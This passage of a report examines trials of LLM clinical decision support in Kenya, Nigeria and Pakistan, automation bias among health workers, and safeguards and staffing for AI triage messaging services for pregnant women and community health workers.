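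Even then, the tool did little at first. Penda also ran it silently for a comparison group of officers, who couldn't see the alerts. In the first weeks, both groups ended 35 to 40 percent of visits with a red problem uncorrected. Penda then sped up the software, appointed respected colleagues as coaches, and showed officers how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. Officers with the tool also came to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place, so they had apparently learned either to treat patients better or to write notes that didn't set off alerts.

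### What reviewers saw in the records

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the written records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

The main results cover the seven weeks from 1 March, when the coaching took place. The published figures imply roughly these error rates:

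| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

In the month before, treatment errors were only 4 percent less common with the tool, which could be chance.

The physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. That rate may reflect the raters' judgment as much as the quality of care, because two physicians who rated the same record agreed only modestly more often than chance. Random disagreement between raters makes a real improvement harder to detect, but it doesn't make care look better when it hasn't improved.

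If reviewers shared a preference for fuller notes, that could explain some of the tool's apparent benefit. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in history and examination, where writing more down helps the rating most. A reviewer can't tell from the record whether an officer examined the patient more carefully or only typed more. When Korom and colleagues had LLMs rate the records, the tool's effect on treatment errors looked even larger (22 percent with GPT-4.1). They suspect that officers who get feedback from an LLM may write notes that score well with LLMs.

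Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. About a week after the visit, 3.8 percent of those treated with the tool and 4.3 percent of the others said they weren't feeling better, but only about 38 percent answered the follow-up call. Such reports can also be misleading. Only 8 percent of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought further care elsewhere, compared with 12 percent of those who had received only appropriate ones, presumably because many patients were satisfied to get any medicine at all.

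Two of the patients in Penda's safety reports died, and the software had produced red alerts for both. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that couldn't see alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, treated in the first weeks, when alerts did not appear reliably. These cases suggest the tool could save lives, but two cases are too few to estimate how often.

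OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the records, and employed several of its authors. Penda's staff had developed the tool. The tool therefore needed an evaluation by researchers who were more independent and had better data on patients.

### What happened to the patients

That trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

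The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher (0.55 to 1.08). The trial's estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

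The records improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly, gave malaria drugs without a positive test, or recognised high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

The LLM cost an average of $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower with the tool. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the $0.04 excludes the record system, training and coaching.

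Some features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned. Some in the comparison group may also have used the tool during the earlier study. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, although a missed warning sign would probably harm them most.

### Why the raw rates and the odds ratio point opposite ways

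The raw rates are slightly worse with the tool but the adjusted result is better, probably because the two groups of officers were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and the others saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

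A made-up example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | Clinic A, sicker patients | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) |
| Without the tool | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of its patients were at clinic A, where failures are more common. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion.

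A few officers with unusually many failures could also shift the raw rates, because the trial recorded 196 failures among 103 officers, or only about two each. The statistical model allows each officer and each clinic to have its own usual failure rate.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and their main tables don't list failures by clinic, so readers can't check whether this is the cause until the team releases the data it has promised. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so they would tend to agree anyway.

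### How many patients it would take to detect a modest benefit

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 percent to 1 percent. Few treatments in primary care, let alone a comment on a note, could be expected to halve the failure rate. For smaller effects, the standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

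where *p₁* and *p₂* are the failure rates without and with the tool. The constant 7.85 gives a trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so the trial's planners increased the number by half. They also allowed for losing a tenth of the patients. With those assumptions, the totals for both groups are:

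| Failure rate without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | about 8,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | about 36,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.7% | about 106,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | about 244,000 |

The planners calculated slightly more cautiously and got 9,000 for the first row. The second row is close to the trial's estimate, so confirming an effect of that size would take about four times as many patients.

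Hospital stays and deaths would be more convincing outcomes, but they are rarer still, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. Two outside academics calculated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in these outcomes, and the team decided not to extend the study.

### What officers did with the red alerts

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had already reviewed the tool's safety retrospectively in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026). In the trial, an expert panel also rated 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It considered 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate.

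Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases, so by its standard officers did not make full use of most of the good advice.

The panel may have been too strict, because it worked from records, which can leave out an officer's good reasons, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. The software can also miss a reason that is in the record. One officer told Korom and colleagues that it gave red alerts for injections even after a note that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

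### The Nigerian experiment

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, compared advice from an LLM with the judgment of a physician who had examined the same patient. They worked at two private clinics in the Nigerian city of Kano, where 21 health workers with three-year diplomas saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. Each visit went as follows:

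1. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan.
2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it.
3. A physician examined the patient separately and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered them.
5. The physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

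Nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the experiment has no patient outcomes. But it provides two checks that the Kenyan record reviews lacked: laboratory results and a physician who had seen the patient.

In response to the LLM's advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions in 54 percent of the plans, the diagnoses in 41 percent and the tests in 33 percent. In 95 percent of visits, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care.

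The physicians on site mostly disagreed. Because of a software error, they always saw the original plan first in the early weeks, so their ratings cover only the roughly 450 later patients whose plans were shown in random order.

| Physicians' rating | Original plan | Change after the LLM's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment not fully appropriate | 64% | −0.9 points (may be chance) |
| Diagnosis missing | 43% | none |
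| Medicine missing | 38% | −2.5 points |
| Care instructions missing | 41% | −2.2 points |
| Wrong or unnecessary medicine | 21% | +0.4 points (may be chance) |
| Tests of little use, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 |

The plans improved very little, despite plenty of room for improvement. The share that could have done severe harm fell by about one percentage point, from around 3 percent. If that drop isn't due to chance, the LLM may be most useful for preventing a few serious mistakes.

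Three academic physicians at a teaching hospital were more favourable about the advice. They reviewed the notes of 59 patients, with two physicians reviewing each patient. These patients were chosen because the on-site physicians had found the original plan especially harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The academic physicians found that the advice reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63 percent. The on-site physicians found a drop of 4 points for the same patients, which could be chance.

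Much of this disagreement concerned high blood pressure. Abaluck and colleagues had instructed the LLM to mention it only if the patient showed signs of severe heart disease, but the one piece of advice they print in full begins with a reading of 163/107 in a patient with a painful leg. The academics gave the plans more credit for treating high blood pressure than the physicians who had met the patients did. Either group could be right. The academics may have been thinking of the long-term risk of stroke, and the physicians may have doubted that the patients would keep taking the pills.

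The laboratory tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, also showed no clear gain. Health workers had ordered malaria tests that turned out to be unnecessary for 52 percent of patients, and the advice reduced this to 48 percent. It also led them to add 27 anaemia tests, which found one case, and 15 urine tests, which found one more. Of the 49 patients with anaemia, the original plans missed 45 and the revised plans 44. The advice did not significantly reduce wrong treatment for the three conditions.

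Here too, agreement with a physician doesn't show that a decision was correct. The physicians also missed 45 of the 49 anaemia cases. They missed 6 of the 15 malaria cases, while the unassisted health workers, who tested far more people, missed 2.

### Sorting good advice from bad

Abaluck and colleagues also examined why so many changes did so little good. The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53 percent would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35 percent would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. These percentages are approximate because another LLM, GPT-5, classified the changes.

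The published averages imply that health workers were only slightly more likely to follow good advice than bad: they followed 37 percent of the suggestions that would have brought them closer to agreeing with the physician and 34 percent of those that would have moved them further away. In one case, the LLM advised a health worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker instead removed the test and kept the malaria drug for the patient, who did have malaria.

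Satisfaction surveys don't reveal this problem. Health workers reported an LLM error in only 0.5 percent of visits, perhaps because they had to explain each one in writing, but when they left the study, 56 percent said that the LLM sometimes made errors. At Penda, every officer who answered the survey said that AI Consult improved care. Such answers are evidence that staff will use a tool, which is necessary but doesn't show that it works.

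### Physicians and written cases in Pakistan

A trial in Pakistan had much better results, but it used written cases instead of real patients. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six cases. Those who could use GPT-4o as well as ordinary online sources scored 71 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43 percent for those with ordinary sources only. Both groups took about the same time.

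GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so the physicians evidently rejected some of its good answers. But according to LUMS, the Pakistani university that led the trial, physicians did better than the model in 31 percent of cases. Those cases involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to have missed.

An earlier American trial found almost no benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that 50 physicians scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training in using LLMs, including noticing their errors, and LUMS considers such training essential. That is plausible, but the Pakistani trial didn't test it because both groups received the training. The Pakistani comparison group also scored far lower than the American one, which left more room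 to improve.

This suggests that an LLM can help health workers a lot when the case description is complete and they know how to use the advice. In a clinic, someone first has to gather the facts that a written case already includes.

### Why better records did not clearly mean better care

Weak models are one possible explanation. GPT-4o is now old, and Abaluck and colleagues don't name the LLM they used. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) describes a comparison of an LLM with hundreds of clinicians, partly on real emergency department records. The researchers considered the results good enough to justify clinical trials. A better model would probably have helped in Nigeria, where nearly half the suggestions didn't bring the plan closer to the physician's. It would have made less difference to Penda's red alerts, because the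 panel approved 92 percent of the advice but officers fully followed only a fifth of it.

Treatment failure was rare in the Kenyan trial, so a real benefit would have been hard to detect. Suppose the tool prevents 16 percent of diagnostic errors, as the first study found, and every treatment failure results from such an error, which is surely too generous. Failures would then fall from 2.0 to about 1.7 percent, and a trial would need about 100,000 patients to detect that reliably. The Kenyan trial had fewer than 10,000. Its result is therefore compatible with the improvement in the records and doesn't show that the improvement was worthless to patients.

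Rarity can't explain the Nigerian result, because the physicians there found fault with nearly two-thirds of the original plans. Missing examination findings are a more plausible explanation. The LLM and the academic reviewers relied on notes, whereas the on-site physicians could use what they had seen and heard. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by replacing the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's and asking the LLM for new advice. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. Better examinations would therefore help only a little, unless the physicians' notes also left out important findings.

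Health workers may also have written better notes without providing better care. The longer notes at Penda and the large improvement in recorded histories fit this explanation, as does the lack of change in specific prescribing decisions during the trial. But better notes can't fully explain the results, because spending on antibiotics fell in Kenya and the Nigerian health workers changed more than half of their prescriptions. The physicians who had seen the patients didn't find the new plans much better.

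AI Consult probably improves some decisions at Penda, but with a benefit to patients too small for this trial to detect. Trial author Bilal Mateen, quoted by Epocrates, also says that turning better decisions into measurable benefit is the hard part. In Nigeria, the more convincing explanation is that the advice varied in quality and the health workers couldn't tell the good from the bad. A health service evaluating such a tool should have a physician re-examine a random sample of patients, as in Kano, because reviewing the records alone will probably make the tool look better than it is.

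### Would it work in a rural public clinic?

All the clinics in these studies were private and urban. Penda has used electronic records since 2017, has a laboratory and a pharmacy at its clinics, and regularly audits its staff. Before it had an LLM, it introduced a system of fixed reminders and other improvements, and within a year the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from about 40 percent to over 90 percent. At the smaller of the two clinics in Kano, a physician was always available by video or phone.

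Agweyu and colleagues reasonably argue that the benefit may be greater in a rural public clinic, where staff make more errors and have nobody to ask. If treatment fails for 6 percent of patients instead of 2 percent, the same relative improvement helps three times as many people, and a smaller trial could detect it.

But that benefit is also harder to get. AI Consult needs the officer to type the record during the visit, and even some Penda officers used to type it afterwards, when the advice came too late. Many public clinics keep their records on paper. Without a reliable internet connection, the comments arrive late or not at all. With fewer tests and less thorough notes, the LLM has less information, and it may recommend a test that the clinic can't do or a medicine that is out of stock. Penda's clinics are much better stocked than most, but their officers still asked for advice that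 better reflected which drugs were available locally.

The tool may also lengthen visits. In the first Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. An extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add more than three hours to the day of an officer who sees 60 patients.

Coaching may be the hardest part to copy. The tool had little measurable effect on diagnosis or treatment until Penda's managers began tracking how each officer responded to alerts and sending coaches to those who ignored them. The LLM itself would cost about $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 annual visits. A ministry that pays for the LLM but not for supervisors will probably get results closer to those of Penda's first month.

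## Catching errors when few clinicians are watching

Organisations that deploy medical AI usually promise that a person will check its output. To catch an error, that person has to notice it, have time to look into it, know enough to correct it, and be able to act on it. In a hospital, several people share this work. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose that the doctor missed, and a senior colleague can settle a doubtful case, but a nurse working alone at a rural health post has to do all of it.

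Errors are hard to notice when the output looks normal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Nurses also can't catch errors in messages they never see. *SIM-UT* (2026), a study of how to test triage chatbots, notes that patients may play down their symptoms because they are frightened, can't afford care or can't miss a day's work. The chatbot may then rate the message as routine and answer it without involving a nurse.

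The person checking may also be wrong when the software is right. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a community health worker in India who believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food. A chatbot correctly advised taking them in the morning on an empty stomach, but when she asked her supervisor, a nurse-midwife, the supervisor supported her mistaken belief.

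Clinicians are also short of time. A clinical officer who sees 50 patients in eight hours has less than ten minutes to examine each one, write notes and read any comments from the AI. An officer who rightly doubts the AI's advice may have no laboratory to check it and no colleague to call.

### The Kenyan safety review

The most detailed figures on errors that get past a health worker come from the first version of Penda Health's AI Consult, which officers had to open by pressing a button. In a safety review by Agweyu and colleagues, Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which an officer had asked for the tool's full advice. The physicians compared the officer's first note, the advice and the final note.

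Hallucinations, meaning invented or clinically wrong statements, appeared in 50 visits (3.4 percent). In one case, the LLM read "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In 115 visits (7.8 percent), the advice included a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate medicine. The physicians considered 37 of these a major concern. Of the 115 visits, officers fully adopted the potentially harmful recommendation in 25 and partly adopted it in 42, so it affected the final record in 67.

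The officers' own notes were riskier than the advice. The physicians had safety concerns about 547 of the notes (37 percent), and the tool helped reduce the risk in 118 visits (8.0 percent). According to the paper's abstract, the risk was fully removed in all 118 visits, but according to its results section, it was fully removed in 67 and partly removed in 51.

Officers acted on 58 percent of the harmful advice, while the tool reduced the risk in only 22 percent of the risky notes. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice. The difference may be less alarming than it looks, because when the team re-examined the major cases, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer could "follow" that advice by leaving the note alone, whereas good advice usually required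 a change. But the result for the patient is the same, and these cases show that the LLM and the officer can make the same mistake.

The next table applies these rates to a clinic with 50 visits a day. One column shows the results if the officer uses the tool in every visit, and the other shows them if use is at Penda's average of 47 percent.

| | Share of reviewed visits | Per day, tool used in all 50 visits | Per day, tool used in 47% of visits |
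|---|---|---|---|
| Advice includes a hallucination | 3.4% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Advice includes a harmful recommendation | 7.8% | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Harmful recommendation affects the final record | 4.6% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Risk in the officer's note fully removed | 4.6% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Risk in the officer's note partly removed | 3.5% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Officer continues with a risky plan | 29% | 14 | 7 |

These numbers depend on four doubtful assumptions: that the clinic has the same mix of patients as Penda, that its notes and the advice are equally good, that its officer responds in the same way, and that the physicians' ratings were right. One physician contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. A rural clinic's notes are probably worse, and in the review 14 percent of the best notes had a safety concern, compared with 63 percent of the worst. With worse notes, the tool would have more mistakes to correct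 and less information to work with.

Still, the table allows a rough estimate. If the clinic used the tool constantly, harmful advice would affect the records of about 57 visits in a 25-day month. A supervisor who comes once a month and reads 20 of the 1,250 records would, on average, see about one of the affected records.

### When health workers trust the AI too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. At Penda, officers more often made the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, but several experiments show that wrong advice can mislead even trained clinicians.

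In a trial in Pakistan, summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers planted serious mistakes in the suggestions given to half of them, and this group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower than those of the group given suggestions without errors. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, so training of that length doesn't fully protect against bad advice.

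Community health workers have far less protection against chatbot errors. ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot for India's ASHAs, community health workers with three to four weeks of initial training. Ramjee and colleagues gave it to 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan in 2024, after about 15 minutes of training that included a warning about errors. The women first asked it questions they could already answer. When it got these right, they gradually stopped checking. They said they would be more inclined to believe the chatbot than their nurse-midwife if the two disagreed, partly because its welcome message mentioned the state health ministry.

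Their trust was reasonable, since two doctors who reviewed samples of the answers rated them 85 and 94 percent accurate. But someone who has seen 20 right answers in a row has good reason to check less, and is then more likely to miss the next wrong one. The study was small, and the researchers interviewed only active users, who probably trusted the chatbot more than others did.

Experience only partly helps clinicians catch AI errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI ratings. When the AI rating was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

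Showing sources, a common safeguard, can make clinicians less likely to catch errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), LLM advice raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 71 to 83 percent. When the advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, they adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time instead of 34, but resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time instead of 92. A health worker without access to the cited guideline, or time to read it, would presumably find wrong advice even harder to resist.

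Time pressure may also matter. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. They abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, and corrected a wrong one because of good advice in 29. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the errors larger.

Health workers in the Nigerian experiment followed good suggestions hardly more often than bad ones, so telling staff to be careful is unlikely to be enough. A programme can measure over-reliance in training by giving staff written cases with some wrong advice and counting how often they reject it. It can also have them write down their own plan before they see the AI's, as the health workers in Nigeria did, so that there is at least a record of which decisions the AI changed.

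### How many minutes each message gets

In a message service, the first limit on human review is simple arithmetic. PROMPTS, the Kenyan text service for pregnant women, flags about 1,050 messages a day as possibly urgent. According to NPR, 18 nurses monitor, audit and answer questions around the clock. If they work in three equal eight-hour shifts, six are on duty at any time, and the time available for each flagged message is

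18 × 480 minutes / 1,050 = 8.2 minutes

That would be enough to read the woman's earlier questions and make a short call, but only if nobody takes a day off or does anything else. The table below subtracts other work one step at a time, then shows what happens if the number of users doubles with the same number of nurses.

| | Minutes per flagged message now | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 18 nurses, seven days a week | 8.2 | 4.1 |
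| Each nurse works five days in seven | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| They also answer 1,050 routine questions a day (later 2,100), at two minutes each | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| They also audit 200 automated answers a day (later 400), at two minutes each | 3.5 | 0.6 |

The first doubling in the table halves the time available per message, but the last cuts it to about a sixth, because the other work also doubles and leaves less time for messages. If a nurse needs two minutes to read each flagged message and one in eight leads to a 15-minute call, each flagged message takes 3.9 minutes on average. The nurses would then already be slightly short of time.

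Jacaranda Health, which runs PROMPTS, may divide the work differently. The table assumes that AI answers 86 percent of questions, the higher of the two published shares. If AI answers only 70 percent, the lower share, routine questions alone would take more time than the nurses have, so other staff probably answer many of them. But messages don't arrive evenly. If half of the day's flagged messages arrive in one shift, its six nurses have 5.5 minutes for each, before any deductions.

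The service is still growing, from about 12,000 questions a day in February 2025, according to IDRC, to 15,000 in September 2026. If the number of questions doubled, Jacaranda would need 36 nurses to keep the same time per message. Otherwise it would have to automate more answers or flag fewer messages, and both make it more likely that an emergency gets an automated reply.

### Safeguards for a message service

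PROMPTS sends urgent messages, such as a woman's report of bleeding, to a nurse instead of relying on an LLM's reply. Where no nurse is available, a chatbot can send a reply that experts wrote in advance, which removes the risk that the LLM invents something. Both methods fail if the software doesn't recognise the emergency.

The Indian chatbot *MATRI* therefore checks twice, once before the LLM answers and once after it has drafted a reply. Its developers tested it on 450 messages in three languages, 270 of which described patients who needed care immediately or that day. The system missed 31 of those 270. It issued 263 warnings, 24 of which were false alarms. The first check produced 103 of the warnings and the second produced 160, so the first check alone would have missed most of the patients who needed care.

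**Refusing when unsure.** ASHABot answers only from documents doctors have chosen, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. In a pilot with 374 questions, it declined 75 and answered 9 of the other 299 (3 percent) wrongly. Health workers said these refusals made them trust it more, but a refusal only helps if someone else can answer the question.

ASHABot forwarded questions it couldn't answer to 15 nurse-midwives and waited until at least three agreed. If each nurse is right 80 percent of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time. The gain disappears if they share the same wrong belief, as might happen with the iron tablets.

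In practice the method failed because it produced too few answers, too late. The chatbot sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 prompts about 264 questions, and they agreed to answer only 1,491 times. Only 19 questions got a consensus answer, which took 59 hours on average. By then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere.

The nurse-midwives were busy, got nothing for the extra work and never answered after 5 p.m. Some questions were too vague, and the system gave the nurse-midwives no way to ask for details. When the system turned the vaccine name "BCG" into "BCC", one nurse-midwife ignored the question because she assumed it was about a vaccine she didn't know. Asking for consensus may suit questions that can wait, such as how to improve a guideline, but an urgent question needs one named person who is on duty and has paid time to answer.

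**Auditing routine answers.** Nurses need to read some of the messages that the software rated as routine, because any emergencies it missed will be among them. If one in 930 of these messages is a missed emergency, as assumed earlier, nurses who read a random sample of 200 a day would find one about every five days.

A targeted sample can find many more missed emergencies. If two-thirds of them are among the tenth of messages that mention a symptom or come from women who write again the same day, one in 140 of those messages is a missed emergency, and reviewing 200 of them a day would find about 1.4. The service still needs a smaller random sample of the other messages to estimate how many emergencies it misses there. Nurses also have to review messages quickly, because finding a missed emergency a week later can help improve the software but may be too late to help the patient.

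**Calling patients back.** A call can reveal things that reviewing messages can't, such as a symptom the patient left out. On an older page, *Helpdesk Stories*, Jacaranda promises a call within an hour of a flagged message. A service can also call a random sample of the people it advised to stay at home, a day or two later. Many won't answer, so the service needs to try more than once or ask a community health worker to visit.

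Contact between patients and clinicians can fail without the staff noticing. HelpMum Africa, a Nigerian non-profit, runs a WhatsApp chatbot that sends mothers a weekly pregnancy guide and, a second later, an offer to speak with a medical professional. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (Adepoju, Omolaiye and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.6 percent of 4,869 such offers never arrived. WhatsApp delivers ordinary messages from an organisation only within 24 hours of the user's last message. After that, it accepts only templates approved in advance by its owner, Meta. The guide was an approved template, but the offer was an ordinary message, so WhatsApp did not deliver it outside the 24-hour window.

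All 206 offers sent within the 24 hours arrived. Adepoju and colleagues estimate that an approved template would reach 81% to 87% of the other mothers, compared with about 17% if the service waited up to a week for them to write again. The estimate assumes that Meta would approve the template and that it would arrive as reliably as existing ones. A weekly count of failed messages by type, taken from the service's own logs, would have revealed the problem.

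**Having a fallback**

Even a large service can shut down quickly. In Rwanda, Babyl used AI chatbots to triage patients and connect them with remote clinicians. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026) reports that Babyl had enrolled 2 million people and reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities before it stopped in September 2023, despite an initial ten-year agreement with the government. The study describes the halt as a pause for redesign and attributes it to several problems, including poor integration with health centres and unstable financing. allAfrica reported that the halt came after a rescue deal collapsed for the parent company, Babylon Health, which had already closed its American business.

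A health ministry therefore needs a plan that works without the supplier. This can be as simple as a printed list of danger signs, a phone number that a nurse answers, and a copy of the patient records in a format that other software can read. For network failures, developers are working on assistants that run on the phone, such as the one for maternal health in *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026). Without a connection, such an assistant could detect a danger sign but couldn't alert a nurse.

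### When the referral is right but care is out of reach

The tests described so far would count a chatbot's advice as correct if it rightly told a woman to go to hospital, even if the advice didn't help her. The hospital may be hours away, and the nearest clinic may be closed or out of the medicine she needs.

Suppose a chatbot recognises 90 percent of emergencies, 80 percent of those patients decide to seek care, 80 percent of those reach a facility in time, and 80 percent of those find the staff and medicines they need. Then only 46 percent of the emergencies get proper care (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Raising the chatbot's sensitivity to 96 percent would increase this to 49 percent, while better transport that gets 95 percent there in time would increase it to 55 percent. These numbers are made up, but a ministry can estimate its own and may find that an ambulance contract helps more than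 a better model. NPR reports that delays in seeking care contribute to almost a third of maternal deaths in Kenya, so advice to go sooner would do little to prevent the rest.

Triage can also be less accurate when families can't get care. A mother who knows she can't pay for the hospital has a reason to describe her child's illness as mild. One of the ASHAs in Rajasthan remembered families who couldn't afford hospital treatment for a baby, so she asked the chatbot how to care for babies with low birth weight at home. A chatbot that can only repeat "go to hospital" can't help her. It also needs to give advice from clinicians on what to do on the way and what to do if the family can't go.

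Some services also try to arrange the care. Jacaranda Health's *Faith's Story* describes how an emergency dispatch company took a pregnant woman in Kakamega County from her home to hospital after she reported bleeding. The nurse who calls a patient can also help by first phoning the hospital to ask whether it is open and has blood or the right medicine. If not, she can send the patient elsewhere before the family has spent its money on transport. The staffing calculation above didn't include the time this takes.

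AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI* reports that 90 percent of the high-risk cases flagged by PROMPTS receive timely hospital care. AI4D, which helped fund the service, doesn't explain how this was measured. The figure also leaves out emergencies that the software didn't flag. Jacaranda could check the 90 percent figure by comparing a random sample of flagged cases with hospital admission records. It could count patients it can't trace as a separate group, since they may be the ones who never arrived.

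### What is known about harm to patients

In the Kenyan safety review of AI Consult, follow-up found no harm to patients from the harmful recommendations. In the later Kenyan trial, independent reviewers examined 33 serious events (27 hospital stays and 6 deaths) and attributed none of them to the tool.

This is reassuring, but the numbers are too small to rule out rare harm. If no injury follows in 67 cases where an officer acted on harmful advice, the true injury rate in such cases could still be as high as 3/67, or 4.5 percent. The trial followed 4,693 patients treated with the tool, so the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 1,600. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 patients. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial can't establish how common rare harms are.

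Reviewers may also fail to recognise harm in a patient's record. If an officer mistakes a child's pneumonia for a cold and the AI doesn't flag the error, the record shows an ordinary visit for a cough. If the child then dies at home, the clinic may never find out. A chatbot that wrongly reassures a patient leaves even less evidence, because no health worker has seen the patient.

Reliable figures on patients harmed by these systems are scarce, probably in large part because few services collect them. Penda's follow-up required research staff and outside funding. According to the safety review, developers and health services have little reason to take on the burden of monitoring a tool after launch unless a rule requires it. Models also change, so one version's safety record may not apply to the next.

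A basic incident record would not cost much. For each suspected error, it would include what the patient reported, what the AI answered, which version was running, what the health worker did, and how the patient was a week later. Getting people to report would be harder. In Rajasthan, some nurse-midwives left questions unanswered because they didn't want to admit on the record that they didn't know. Health workers will presumably be just as reluctant to report an error if the report can count against them.

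## Who answers when the software is wrong

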